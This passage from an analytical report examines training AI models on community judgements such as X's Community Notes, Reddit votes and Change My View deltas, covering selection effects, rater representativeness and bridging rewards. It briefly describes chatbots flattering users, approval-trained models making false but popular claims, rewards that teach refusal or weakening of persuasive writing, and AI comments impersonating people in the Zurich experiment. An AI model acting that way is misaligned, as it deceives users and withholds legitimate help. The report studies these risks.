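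Even the high score comes from an easy version of the task. Xing and colleagues removed every note that still needed more ratings, the great majority on X, so their models only had to distinguish clear successes from clear failures. A reward model also has to grade everything in between. The dataset is also less useful for preference pairs than its size suggests, because only 4,557 of the posts, or 4.3 per cent, had both a successful note and a failed one.

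### CN Grok

X has since deployed CN Grok, a version of the Grok model with extra post-training to research and write notes. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, say the training drew on what people had previously found helpful. They do not say whether the reward was a predicted intercept, so it is unclear whether CN Grok is an example of RLCF in the strict sense.

CN Grok works inside a larger system called the Community Writer, in which ratings affect almost every stage:

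1. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the system works on those first.
2. CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 each research the post and write up to three drafts. Either can decline if the post needs no note.
3. A small classifier, trained on raters' past verdicts and the reasons they gave, picks the best draft from each.
4. Several filters reject weak drafts. One is another Grok model trained to predict helpful status. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
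5. After submission, a further model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X displayed, but its notes received only 22 per cent of ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as other notes. Its share of ratings was low partly because the deletion model withdraws weak notes before many people have rated them.

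None of these figures shows what CN Grok learned from its training. The system's results combine notes from CN Grok and Grok 4.20, and both benefit from the same choice of posts, filters and deletions. Miller and colleagues report no result for either model alone. Their comparison with other AI writers is also inconclusive about the training. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had a higher success rate than the other AI writers combined, but the difference was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.037). The other writers also drew more of their posts from feeds where notes are more likely to succeed.

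X could probably compare CN Grok with Grok 4.20 using data it already has. When both models produced a draft that passed the filters, the system submitted CN Grok's, and on a random 10 per cent of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing the ratings within those pairs would hold the post constant. The test would be imperfect because the models work from different prompts and the filters would already have removed each model's worst drafts. Outsiders would struggle to run a substitute test because X forbids them to train foundation models on its content.

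### Writers without training on ratings

AI note writers without this training set a high standard for CN Grok. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They prompted Grok-4-fast to search for evidence from sources across the political spectrum, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The writer published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

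Li and Bakker did not train either model on ratings or show existing notes to the one that wrote the drafts. Ratings were used only at the end, when X's small classifier checked each draft. Raters nevertheless judged the AI notes more favourably than the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average intercept, 0.21 against 0.18.

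Good search, a careful prompt and a final filter already produce notes that do better than most volunteers' notes, so a high success rate for AI notes is not evidence that training on community ratings works. To justify the training, CN Grok would have to beat a writer that uses only those methods on the same posts. It might do so among right-leaning raters, where the AI notes' advantage was small. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC, CNN and the fact-checker Snopes far more often than human writers did, and right-leaning raters may trust those sources less, though the study did not test this explanation. A model trained on ratings could learn to cite a court record or a politician's own speech where one exists, and to avoid claims that only a distrusted source supports.

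*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the think tank R Street, covers all 24 AI accounts that wrote notes between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 31,464 notes. X displayed AI notes about twice as often as human ones, and the gap was wider on political subjects, where it displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human notes. But in Li and Bakker's data, X displayed human notes more often.

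| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful, R Street | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Rated not helpful, Li and Bakker | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the reversal. R Street compared all AI notes with all human notes, on any post. X offers AI writers posts that users have already flagged and limits how many notes an unsuccessful AI writer can submit, whereas people may write about anything. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that their AI writer had chosen. On those posts, the AI notes were at a disadvantage because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. Neither display rate measures quality cleanly. R Street also could not identify most of the operators or their models, so its figures don't distinguish writers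 trained on ratings from the rest.

Both evaluations found that AI writers added notes to posts that did not need them. In R Street's data, this was the most common complaint when raters marked an AI note as unhelpful. Some of these notes accurately corrected jokes. AI notes drew fewer complaints about opinion and bias than human notes did. Current models therefore already manage the tone that bridging rewards well, but they have more to learn about when a correction is welcome.

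A model can also learn from earlier notes without changing its weights. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, a system that writes health notes, has a language model review each attempt, and stores the lessons for later posts. One lesson might be to check the original source of a striking statistic. A judge based on GPT-4.1 preferred EvoNote's notes to human ones in 89.6 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the system's quality, because X's raters had found half of the human notes unhelpful, and no community rater judged EvoNote's. The approach is still attractive for political topics because a person can read the stored lessons and delete a partisan one, which is impossible with a change to a model's weights.

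### From notes to political conversation

A successful note usually corrects one factual claim, which its writer chose from many, and links to the evidence. In June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of the 682,889 posts that the largest feed offered it, and X displayed its notes on 946. A model trained on such notes would be trained on few of the value questions that a chatbot cannot skip.

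The experiments with group statements are closer to these questions. In 40.8 per cent of cases where members of a group disagreed about a policy, Bakker and colleagues' system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. This is more encouraging than Stray's guess that the best answer on Gaza might satisfy a fifth of each side. But the groups were small, all the participants lived in one country, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke extreme views.

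A statement that everyone accepts can also be a poor description of what they think. In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce deaths and pollution, and the others were broadly content with the present ones. The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," and went on to call for stricter enforcement and for teaching drivers about pollution. It included some of the dissenter's reasons but left out the proposal to lower limits. The group might reasonably settle for that, but it would mislead a student who asked a chatbot what people disagree about.

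Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The Habermas Machine's designers reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a continuing disagreement. A developer could apply this idea by asking raters, as Stray proposes, whether an answer describes their side fairly instead of whether they agree with it. Community Notes asks whether a note is helpful, which is closer to asking about fairness than about agreement, though helpfulness is not the same as fairness.

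A chatbot also talks to one person at a time, so the user's opponents never see the conversation, whereas people from both sides can read a public note and object to it. Bakker and colleagues tested the effect of leaving people out by secretly having the system write some statements without certain members' opinions. On a seven-point scale, those members agreed with the statements about half a point less than the others did, although they rated the quality about the same. A chatbot's answer that suits its user may therefore seem competent to the user's opponents but still fail to represent their views.

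RLCF could improve on ordinary training, which can teach a model to flatter the user. A simulated jury would include people who reject the user's stance, so an answer that merely echoed the user would lose their predicted approval. Whether this works depends on the reward model. One trained only on ratings of short notes may score a long answer by its resemblance to a note, rewarding brevity, links and a corrective tone.

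Scoring each message separately can miss a slant in the conversation as a whole. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what immigration costs in schooling, then in housing, then in policing. Each reply could be accurate, and a jury drawn from both sides might approve every one, yet the user would have heard nothing about the taxes immigrants pay or the jobs they fill. To catch this, raters would have to judge the whole conversation, and the reward model would have to take all of it as input. Chatbots also raise the question of whether to give way when a user pushes back, which doesn't arise with notes.

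Some users have good reason to ask for one-sided writing, such as a speech for stricter border controls. A good speech would have a low intercept because the other side would dislike it. Applying the bridging reward to every request would therefore teach the model to weaken such speeches or refuse to write them. The reward suits questions where the user wants to be informed. For persuasive writing, raters could instead judge whether the model would help an opponent equally well.

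*Supernotes* suggests a way to collect suitable ratings. Its paid participants also rated ten existing notes that had sharply divided X's volunteer raters. Those ratings were used to place the participants on the same viewpoint axis as the volunteers, without asking about their politics. A developer could place crowd raters in the same way and then have them rate chatbot conversations on contentious subjects. The new ratings would cover the kind of text the model will write, while the community's ratings would provide the measure of viewpoint. This measure would have the same limits as X's axis, including its neglect of disagreements about trust in institutions.

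### How to tell whether it worked

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test that could help measure the effect of such training. As of October 2025, OpenAI's test consisted of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the wording on each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The range of wording makes the test useful for detecting flattery, since a fair model should not change its account of a subject to match the user's tone.

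The November 2025 version of Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that set the same task from opposite political sides. A language model compares the depth and quality of the two replies, and checks whether each acknowledges opposing views and whether the chatbot refused. This would catch the problem with speeches. But a model that had learned to weaken all persuasive writing equally might still look even-handed, so a developer would also need to check the quality of the speeches.

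Those versions of both tests score replies to single requests, so neither would detect a slant that builds up over a conversation. Both also use a language model as the judge, and Hall has found that such models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. A human evaluation like Stray, Yang and colleagues' would show directly whether people on each side approve of the answers. It should use different people and questions from those in the training data. Fact-checkers should examine the answers separately, because a model trained for approval may produce false claims that both sides like.

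To find out what the community contributes, a developer could train three copies of one model on answers to the same questions. The first would learn from crowd raters' majority choices, the second from the same raters' judgements combined by bridging across viewpoints, and the third from community members' judgements combined in the same way. Comparing the first two would show the effect of bridging, and comparing the last two would show the effect of using a community. None of the projects described here makes both comparisons, and the one closest to ordinary use, CN Grok, has published neither.

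## Which judgements are missing from community records

A developer who pays crowd raters chooses which answers they judge, and each rater normally has to judge every one. Community members choose what to judge, and they ignore most of what they could. If judgements went missing at random, the developer would only have less data. A selection effect arises when judgements of some kinds of text, or some verdicts, go missing more often than others. This can distort the record even if the members are a perfect cross-section of the public.

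Before a developer can train on a judgement, someone has to see the text and decide to judge it, the site has to keep the judgement, and the developer has to be able to obtain it:

chance of entering the data = P(seen) × P(judged if seen) × P(kept if judged) × P(obtainable if kept)

Modest differences at each step multiply. Suppose a community discusses equal numbers of easy and difficult claims. Members see half of each kind, but they judge 40 per cent of the easy claims they see and only 20 per cent of the difficult ones. The site keeps 90 per cent of the judgements on easy claims and 70 per cent of those on difficult claims, and the developer can obtain 90 per cent of what remains. The data then covers 16.2 per cent of the easy claims and 6.3 per cent of the difficult ones, so easy claims make up 72 per cent of the claims in the data, compared with half of those the community discussed.

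### What members choose to judge

Posts do not always receive a judgement when users request one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among posts on X for which at least five users had requested a note, only 17.1 per cent received one that reached helpful status. Once someone has written a note, the site's design affects who sees it. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab that shows contributors ten posts whose notes need more ratings, with the aim of attracting people with different perspectives. According to Miller and colleagues, X also prioritises notes by "top writers" in its notifications, though they made up only 3.5 per cent of active human writers in June 2026. A newcomer's note may therefore collect fewer ratings than an equally good note by a top writer.

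Contributors also rate notes less often when the claim is hard to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that contributors had flagged as misleading. They asked 382 Americans how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. X displayed a note on 9.3 per cent of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0 per cent of those judged hardest. Contributors had proposed just as many notes for the hard claims, but each extra point of difficulty, on a five-point scale, was associated with about six fewer ratings on a post's leading note. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not fall significantly, so raters seem to have skipped these notes more than they rejected them.

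People also found the hard-to-check claims more believable. X displayed notes on 10.5 per cent of the posts that were easy to check, but on only 4.6 per cent of those that were both hard to check and plausible. Weaker notes may explain some of the gap, since notes on hard-to-check claims had slightly fewer links. The measure of difficulty is also rough, because only two people judged each post and they seldom agreed. Wack and colleagues note, however, that such noise usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. A model trained on displayed notes would get more practice at refuting obvious falsehoods than at refuting the claims most likely to deceive its users.

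### Why "undecided" does not mean "bad"

Only 7.9 per cent of the notes written by January 2025 had helpful status, and 88.1 per cent were still undecided. Yet "helpful" made up 59.7 per cent of the 126.9 million individual ratings that Selvam and colleagues count in the same data.

A note can remain undecided because it has too few ratings, or because it has plenty but only one side supports it. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings that helpful status requires in practice. R Street explains that X's algorithm also holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, and gives them the same "needs more ratings" label in case the other side later supports them. More raters would not settle every note, since Miller and colleagues found that among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4 per cent had helpful status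 and 9.0 per cent were rated not helpful, which leaves about four fifths undecided.

How a developer treats undecided notes makes a large difference to the training data. In R Street's data, 8.9 per cent of the human notes count as good if undecided notes are treated as failures, and 68.5 per cent if they are dropped. R Street prefers the second figure as a measure of quality, and suggests that directing raters towards the most successful writers could nearly double the number of notes shown. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that undecided notes would do about as well as decided ones, and some are undecided because only one side supports them.

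Many undecided notes are accurate. Truong and colleagues cite a finding by the campaign group CCDH (2024) that X had failed to show accurate notes on 74 per cent of the misleading posts that had them. Their own simulations suggest that missing ratings keep many good notes from being published. X's algorithm left 1.3 per cent of deserving notes unpublished when every simulated rater judged every note, and more than 40 per cent when ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X. The second simulation also used notes that varied more in quality, so missing ratings may not explain the whole difference.

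### Are divisive topics settled less often?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed the notes that X had released by March 2025. They left out notes with fewer than five ratings and notes arguing that a post needed no correction. This is probably why their overall share of helpful notes, 12.0 per cent, is higher than Selvam and colleagues'. They compared notes about four national elections with all notes from the same weeks.

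| Election | Election notes with helpful status | All notes with helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status. A helpful note appeared on 3 per cent of Elon Musk's annotated posts and on less than 0.1 per cent of those by Kamala Harris's campaign. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the pattern to the algorithm's design, which requires agreement across the main political divide and so leaves notes undecided when raters split along it. This explanation is plausible, but the rates alone do not prove it, because elections may also attract more bad notes that are written to score points and ought to fail.

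One result seems to conflict with this finding. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of a post getting a published note were about three times as high when contributors disputed whether it needed one. But disputes attract attention, and a post with several notes has more chances of getting one published. Both findings can be true if disputes bring in the raters a note needs, and those raters fail to agree only when they split along party lines.

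Developers lose more than the small number of published election notes suggests. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, politics accounted for 65.2 per cent of the annotated posts and 76.6 per cent of the ratings. Contributors therefore put most of their effort into political subjects, and a dataset of helpful notes discards most of it. The individual ratings preserve that work, including evidence of which side objected to a note.

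### Verdicts that change and texts that vanish

Some judgements disappear after members have made them. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2 per cent of 43,782 notes displayed on X between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost helpful status. Notes were more likely to lose it if the post was about politics or health, or if its author was left-leaning. A dataset built from final verdicts will therefore contain fewer corrections of left-leaning authors than X's users saw. X has since added a waiting period to gather more ratings for provisionally helpful notes, which may have reduced these reversals.

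Displaying a note changes who rates it. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings surged after a note was displayed, with people who usually agreed with its writer becoming more supportive and people who usually disagreed becoming more negative. The later ratings are partly a reaction to the note being displayed. X fixes a note's status two weeks after its creation, so the final label depends on how many of these ratings come in before then. A developer who wants judgements of the text itself could use only the ratings from before display, but would lose many of the ratings on notes that were displayed.

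The post under a note may also be missing, and a model can't learn much from a correction without the claim it corrects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could retrieve the posts for only 83.5 per cent of notes, because users had deleted the rest. Users are more likely to delete a post once a note is displayed on it, so the deleted posts probably include some of the clearest cases of a note working.

Forums lose even more of their record, because Reddit blanks removed comments and most moderators' logs are private. Subreddits choose whether to publish their logs, and the moderators of those that do may be more careful than others. Reddit also sometimes bans whole communities. In June 2020 it banned The_Donald and ChapoTrapHouse, two of the political forums whose moderation earlier research had studied.

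### People who stop contributing

Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes that X publishes fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. AI writers have since helped to raise the number of helpful notes, which Miller and colleagues say was 86 per cent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but human writers still leave quickly. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data runs to June 2026, found that 40 per cent of the people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in late 2024.

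If people quit because X never shows their notes, the record will increasingly reflect the judgements of those whose notes meet the algorithm's criteria. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* hypothesised that publication encourages writers to continue. Simply comparing published and unpublished writers can't test this, because skilled and committed writers may both succeed more often and stay longer. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore compared writers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note fell just short, reasoning that chance largely separates the two groups. About 69 per cent of those who fell short wrote again. Publication raised that by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5.

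So the effect could be zero or substantial. Many writers clearly have motives other than seeing their notes displayed, since more than half the usual number kept writing during a short period in May 2025 when X displayed no notes. The test also covers only a first note, and someone who has written twenty notes on immigration and seen none published may well react differently.

People may leave a forum because they think its norms are unfair, and their departure makes the norms look more popular. If 40 of 100 members think the moderators favour one side and 30 of them leave, only 10 of the remaining 70 object. Apparent dissatisfaction falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Later votes and nominations come from the people who stayed. Correcting the later record cannot recover what the others would have said, though their earlier votes may give some idea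 if the site kept them.

### Ways to correct for missing judgements

One remedy is to compare texts using only people who judged all of them. Li and Bakker did this with AI and human notes, because notes that appear later get fewer ratings. This removes any advantage that comes from a different audience, but it left only 13,721 of their 108,169 ratings, about one in eight. With so few ratings per note, the share of notes reaching helpful status fell to around 2 per cent. The method also can't show whether reading one note influenced a rater's opinion of the next. People who judge every text might be unusual too, although Li and Bakker found theirs similar to other raters in leniency and political leaning.

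Weighting keeps all the ratings and gives more influence to those that were unlikely to occur. Each rating counts as 1 divided by the chance that a person of that kind would rate that text. For example, a forum might have 100 regulars and 100 newcomers, where the regulars are harder to please. Reply A attracts mostly newcomers, perhaps because someone linked to it from elsewhere, and reply B attracts mostly regulars.

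| | Newcomers who approved | Regulars who approved | Raw approval | Weighted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 32 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 72% | 60% |
| Reply B | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 58% | 70% |

For reply A, 40 of the 100 newcomers gave a rating, so each of their ratings counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Only 10 of the 100 regulars did, so each of theirs counts as 10. The weighted approval is (32 × 2.5 + 4 × 10) / 200, which is 60 per cent. The same calculation gives reply B 70 per cent, which puts it ahead. Reply B was more popular with both groups, and came second in the raw figures only because more of its ratings came from regulars, who approved less often. A preference pair made from the raw figures would have trained the reward model to prefer the less popular reply.

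The Community Notes algorithm would correct this example without explicit weights, because it estimates each rater's leniency. It can't correct for a difference it doesn't measure, such as whether a rater opens links. Weighting assumes that the newcomers who rated reply A resemble those who didn't. If only newcomers who loved the reply rated it, weighting makes their approval count for even more. Weighting also can't account for a group that gave no ratings. Unequal weights lose information too, so each reply's 50 ratings are worth about 32 equally weighted ones. The most awkward limit is that weighting requires knowing how likely people were to give a rating. X releases its contributors' ratings but not a list of who saw a note without rating it, so an outsider has to estimate those chances.

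A platform could avoid the guesswork by assigning items to members at random, since it would at least have a record of anyone who skipped an assigned note. This would take up volunteers' time and perhaps strain their goodwill, since people who joined to correct a politician may not want to assess a note about a football transfer. The number of extra ratings might be manageable. If 54 per cent of the undecided notes in January 2025 had fewer than ten ratings, as in Miller and colleagues' later figures, bringing all of them up to ten would have taken at most 8.8 million ratings, or 7 per cent of the number X had already collected. Ten ratings from one side would still not decide a note's status, so the platform would have to assign each note to members on both sides.

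The last option is to use a model to predict the missing ratings. This takes none of the volunteers' time, but the data cannot confirm the predictions. Suppose 30 of 100 members rate a comment and 24 approve. Approval among all 100 could be anything from 24 per cent, if everyone who stayed silent disliked it, to 94 per cent, if they all liked it. Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about why they stayed silent. Models usually assume that silence is unrelated to opinion after adjusting for measured characteristics. Wack and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this assumption for notes on difficult claims.

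A developer without a platform's cooperation could draw a random sample of undecided notes or ignored comments and pay people from both sides to judge them. This would show how far off the community's own record is, and would take far fewer paid judgements than a full set of crowd ratings. However, the judgements would reflect the paid raters' standards, which may differ from the members'.

### Permission to use the record

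Much of the surviving record is public but can't be used to train AI. Any registered user can download the Community Notes data under X's developer agreement. Miller and colleagues say that X prohibits using its content to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model". Selvam and colleagues describe a broader ban, under which outsiders may not train models on the text of notes. On that reading, training even a small reward model on the notes would break the terms. X has trained its own Grok models on the same volunteers' work, so the company best placed to test whether the ratings improve a model also sells that model.

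Reddit charges for access to its content, which it licensed to Google and OpenAI in 2024. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had taken users' posts for training without permission, and that October it sued the search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms. Wikipedia publishes its page histories under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution and on the same terms. These differences add another selection effect, because a developer with little money will learn from communities whose records are legally easy to copy, whatever the quality of their political judgement.

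A platform can also permit a use of its records that its members haven't consented to. People on Change My View award deltas to thank someone for an argument, and most of them never considered that a company might use the award to train a persuasive machine. Members objected strongly in April 2025, when the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025 to measure how persuasive the comments were. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a model guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and tailored the argument to match. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators complained to the university. After the outcry,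 the researchers decided not to publish.

Training on old deltas doesn't deceive anyone the way the experiment did, and comparing the two would be unfair to a developer who only reads public posts. But the experiment damaged the record as well as members' trust. Some posters gave deltas to the AI accounts believing they were rewarding a person's experience, and a developer who collects deltas from those months has to find and exclude them. Asking members for permission first would be more respectful, but it would create another gap in the data, because those who refuse are likely to include many who distrust AI companies or the forum's moderators.

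## Whom community members represent, compared with recruited raters

A forum's record would contain only the views of people who had joined, even if it included every judgement and every member agreed to its use. *Online Community and Connection in America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten American adults belong to an online community of some kind, including about half of those aged 18 to 29. These communities rarely focus on politics, so the members of a political forum are a small part of that minority of adults.

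About a third of American adults have left an online community, most often because they lost interest (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). This is less worrying for training data than departures over a forum's politics would be. But people who tire of political argument probably hold milder opinions than those who stay for it, so even these departures may make a forum's record more partisan.

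### Who uses Reddit and X

In 2025, 26 per cent of American adults used Reddit, up from 18 per cent in 2021 (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). About four in ten college graduates used it, compared with 15 per cent of people who had not studied beyond high school. People who regularly get news on a site are probably the most likely to judge political posts there. By August 2026, 9 per cent of adults regularly got news on Reddit and 10 per cent on X (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*). The table shows the demographics of these users a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2025, *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States*).

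| Share of regular American news users | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 67% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 39% | 35% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2% | 9% |
| College graduates | 41% | 36% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 63% | 42% |
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 34% | 56% |

Frequent Reddit users also tend to have higher incomes and are more likely to be managers, according to a pollster's marketing profile, *Reddit's Power Users Could Be a Great Audience For B2B Brands* (He, 2025). None of these surveys shows who votes or moderates, and many people who read a site do neither. The surveys also leave out users in other countries.

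Weighting can correct some of the imbalance, but it makes estimates less precise. People aged 65 or over are about 22 per cent of American adults. If 1,000 raters had the same ages as Reddit's news users, only 20 would be 65 or over, and each would have to count 11 times to match the group's share of the population. The weighted sample would then be only as informative as about 330 equally weighted raters. The estimate of older Americans' views would also depend on 20 people who are unusual for their age in reading Reddit.

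The political makeup of a site's users can change quickly. Gottfried and Park found that 26 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans used X in 2023, compared with 19 and 24 per cent in 2025. A developer who pools several years of ratings from X may therefore be combining two rather different groups of users.

Less is known about the people who rate Community Notes. X's public data identifies each rater by a code and omits age, party and country. The rater factor only places raters relative to one another. Someone with a factor near zero stands between the two camps on Community Notes, but may be well to the left or right of the average voter. X's news audience is a poor guide to the raters' politics, because raters are the few users who volunteered.

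### How few people do most of the work

A few members of a community usually do much of the work. Mündges says a small number of contributors write most of the notes on X, and suspects the same may be true on Meta's platforms. Some of the most active note writers on X are now AI systems.

A few very active voters can skew a reward model even when each member has only one vote on each comment, because the model learns from patterns across the whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 members vote on a forum and ten of them cast half the votes. The effective number of voters, which can be estimated by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of each member's share of the votes, is about 40. If those ten members dislike long comments or distrust economists, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to long comments or to comments that cite economists.

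Crowd ratings can be just as concentrated among a few people. Anthropic's widely used 2022 dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. A forum with thousands of active voters may represent more people, though they may all come from the same part of society.

### What bridging leaves unbalanced

Bridging works well even with an uneven mix of left and right raters, because extra raters on one side barely change a note's intercept. But it does not correct an imbalance that affects both sides equally.

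Suppose a forum uses bridging to score answers about raising the retirement age. On each political side, 15 per cent of raters are 50 or older, the same share as among Reddit's regular news users. One answer makes the change sound painless, and 90 per cent of younger raters approve of it but only 40 per cent of older ones do. Its approval is therefore 82.5 per cent on each side, and it passes with a score of 0.425 under the simplified intercept formula used earlier. If 45 per cent of raters on each side were 50 or older, roughly that group's share of American adults, approval would fall to 67.5 per cent and the answer would fail with a score of 0.275. The left and the right approve at the same rate in both cases, so comparing them would not reveal the age imbalance.

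The same thing could happen with class, if raters on both sides had degrees and office jobs. A developer could require approval from every group separately, but two parties, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 groups. Ten ratings from each would be 240 per answer, far more than most notes on X receive. Pollsters need fewer responses because they estimate the effects of age, education and party separately and then combine them. A developer using this method would need to know each rater's age and education, which community records seldom include.

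Differences between countries are harder to deal with, because the political sides differ too. Tax-funded health care for everyone divides the American left from the right, while in Britain both main parties support it. An answer that bridges the American divide might strike British readers as belaboring a settled question. Meta partly separates its notes by country. Mündges reports that users outside the United States do not see notes by American contributors, and that Meta plans to assess its tests in 16 Latin American countries country by country. A developer whose chatbot is used worldwide would have to decide which country's left and right to balance.

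### Recruiting a broader set of raters

A developer who recruits raters can set quotas for groups that an online community lacks. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, was an early large-scale attempt at this. It recorded the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and compared their answers. Parts of its American and British samples were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But 99 per cent of its 27,172 comparisons were in English. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so the dataset cannot show whether people on opposing sides would approve of the same answer.

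Meta's Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025, is much larger. Despite its name, it contains no records from online communities. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The raters made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, and explained their choice in 44 per cent of cases. In each conversation they chose among four answers, wrote a follow-up message and chose again, for two to four turns. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can look for agreement between groups.

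The comparisons were also spread evenly across raters, with a median of 67 each and an average of 65, which would be very unusual on a forum. Within the dataset, 2,215 people form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The balancing does not cover education or party, so even this unusually careful dataset does not guarantee the political balance that Community Notes is designed to infer.

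A large company can easily afford such data. If a rater makes 20 comparisons an hour, all of Community Alignment would cost between about $330,000 and $1.05 million in wages. But volunteers provide far more judgements than most companies would buy. X had collected 126.9 million ratings by January 2025, which would have cost nearly $180 million at the same speed and the lowest wage used in that estimate.

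### Balanced raters need varied answers

Recruiting the right people achieves little if the answers they see are all alike. To find out how similar the answers are, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each of the five countries by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as asking for travel advice or help with writing. For each request, they chose among an ordinary answer from a Llama model and three answers the researchers had prepared, of which one was balanced and two reflected opposite values.

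The main analysis scored answers on two contrasts known to vary around the world, one between secular and traditional values and the other between self-expression and "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Answers at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, balanced answers 0.5 and answers at the other end 0. In every country, people's average scores varied widely around 0.5. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on both contrasts as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

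The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each participant saw only about 14 requests that tested these values, or seven for each contrast if evenly divided. Someone who chose among the three prepared answers at random would usually score between 0.2 and 0.8, so chance alone could produce much of the spread. People who did not care about these values would also average close to the balanced point. The result is therefore better evidence that the models share a lean than that the public is deeply divided over travel advice. It also concerns broad values, which are related to party politics but distinct from it.

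The models give similar answers, which limits what can be learned from preference data. In a typical set of four answers from one model, traditional values appeared only 15 per cent of the time and survival values 30 per cent. A religious conservative who is offered four secular answers can only pick the least bad one, and a reward model trained on that choice will learn it as a preference for that answer.

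To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for all four answers at once, telling it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised coverage of traditional values to 60 per cent and of survival values to 53 per cent. They then trained Llama models towards each of the four kinds of value. Models fine-tuned on the varied sets of answers beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, while those fine-tuned on ordinary sets beat them about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 different models.

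A language model both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such preferences through training, but not that real users would be happier. A model's version of a traditional answer may also be a caricature. Community records have an advantage here because the comments under a Change My View post about abortion, for example, come from people who hold the views they are defending, and they vary without anyone having to ask for variety. A developer could combine a forum's range of opinion with a panel's balance by showing those comments to recruited raters or having a model turn them into answers.

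### Can a small balanced group judge facts?

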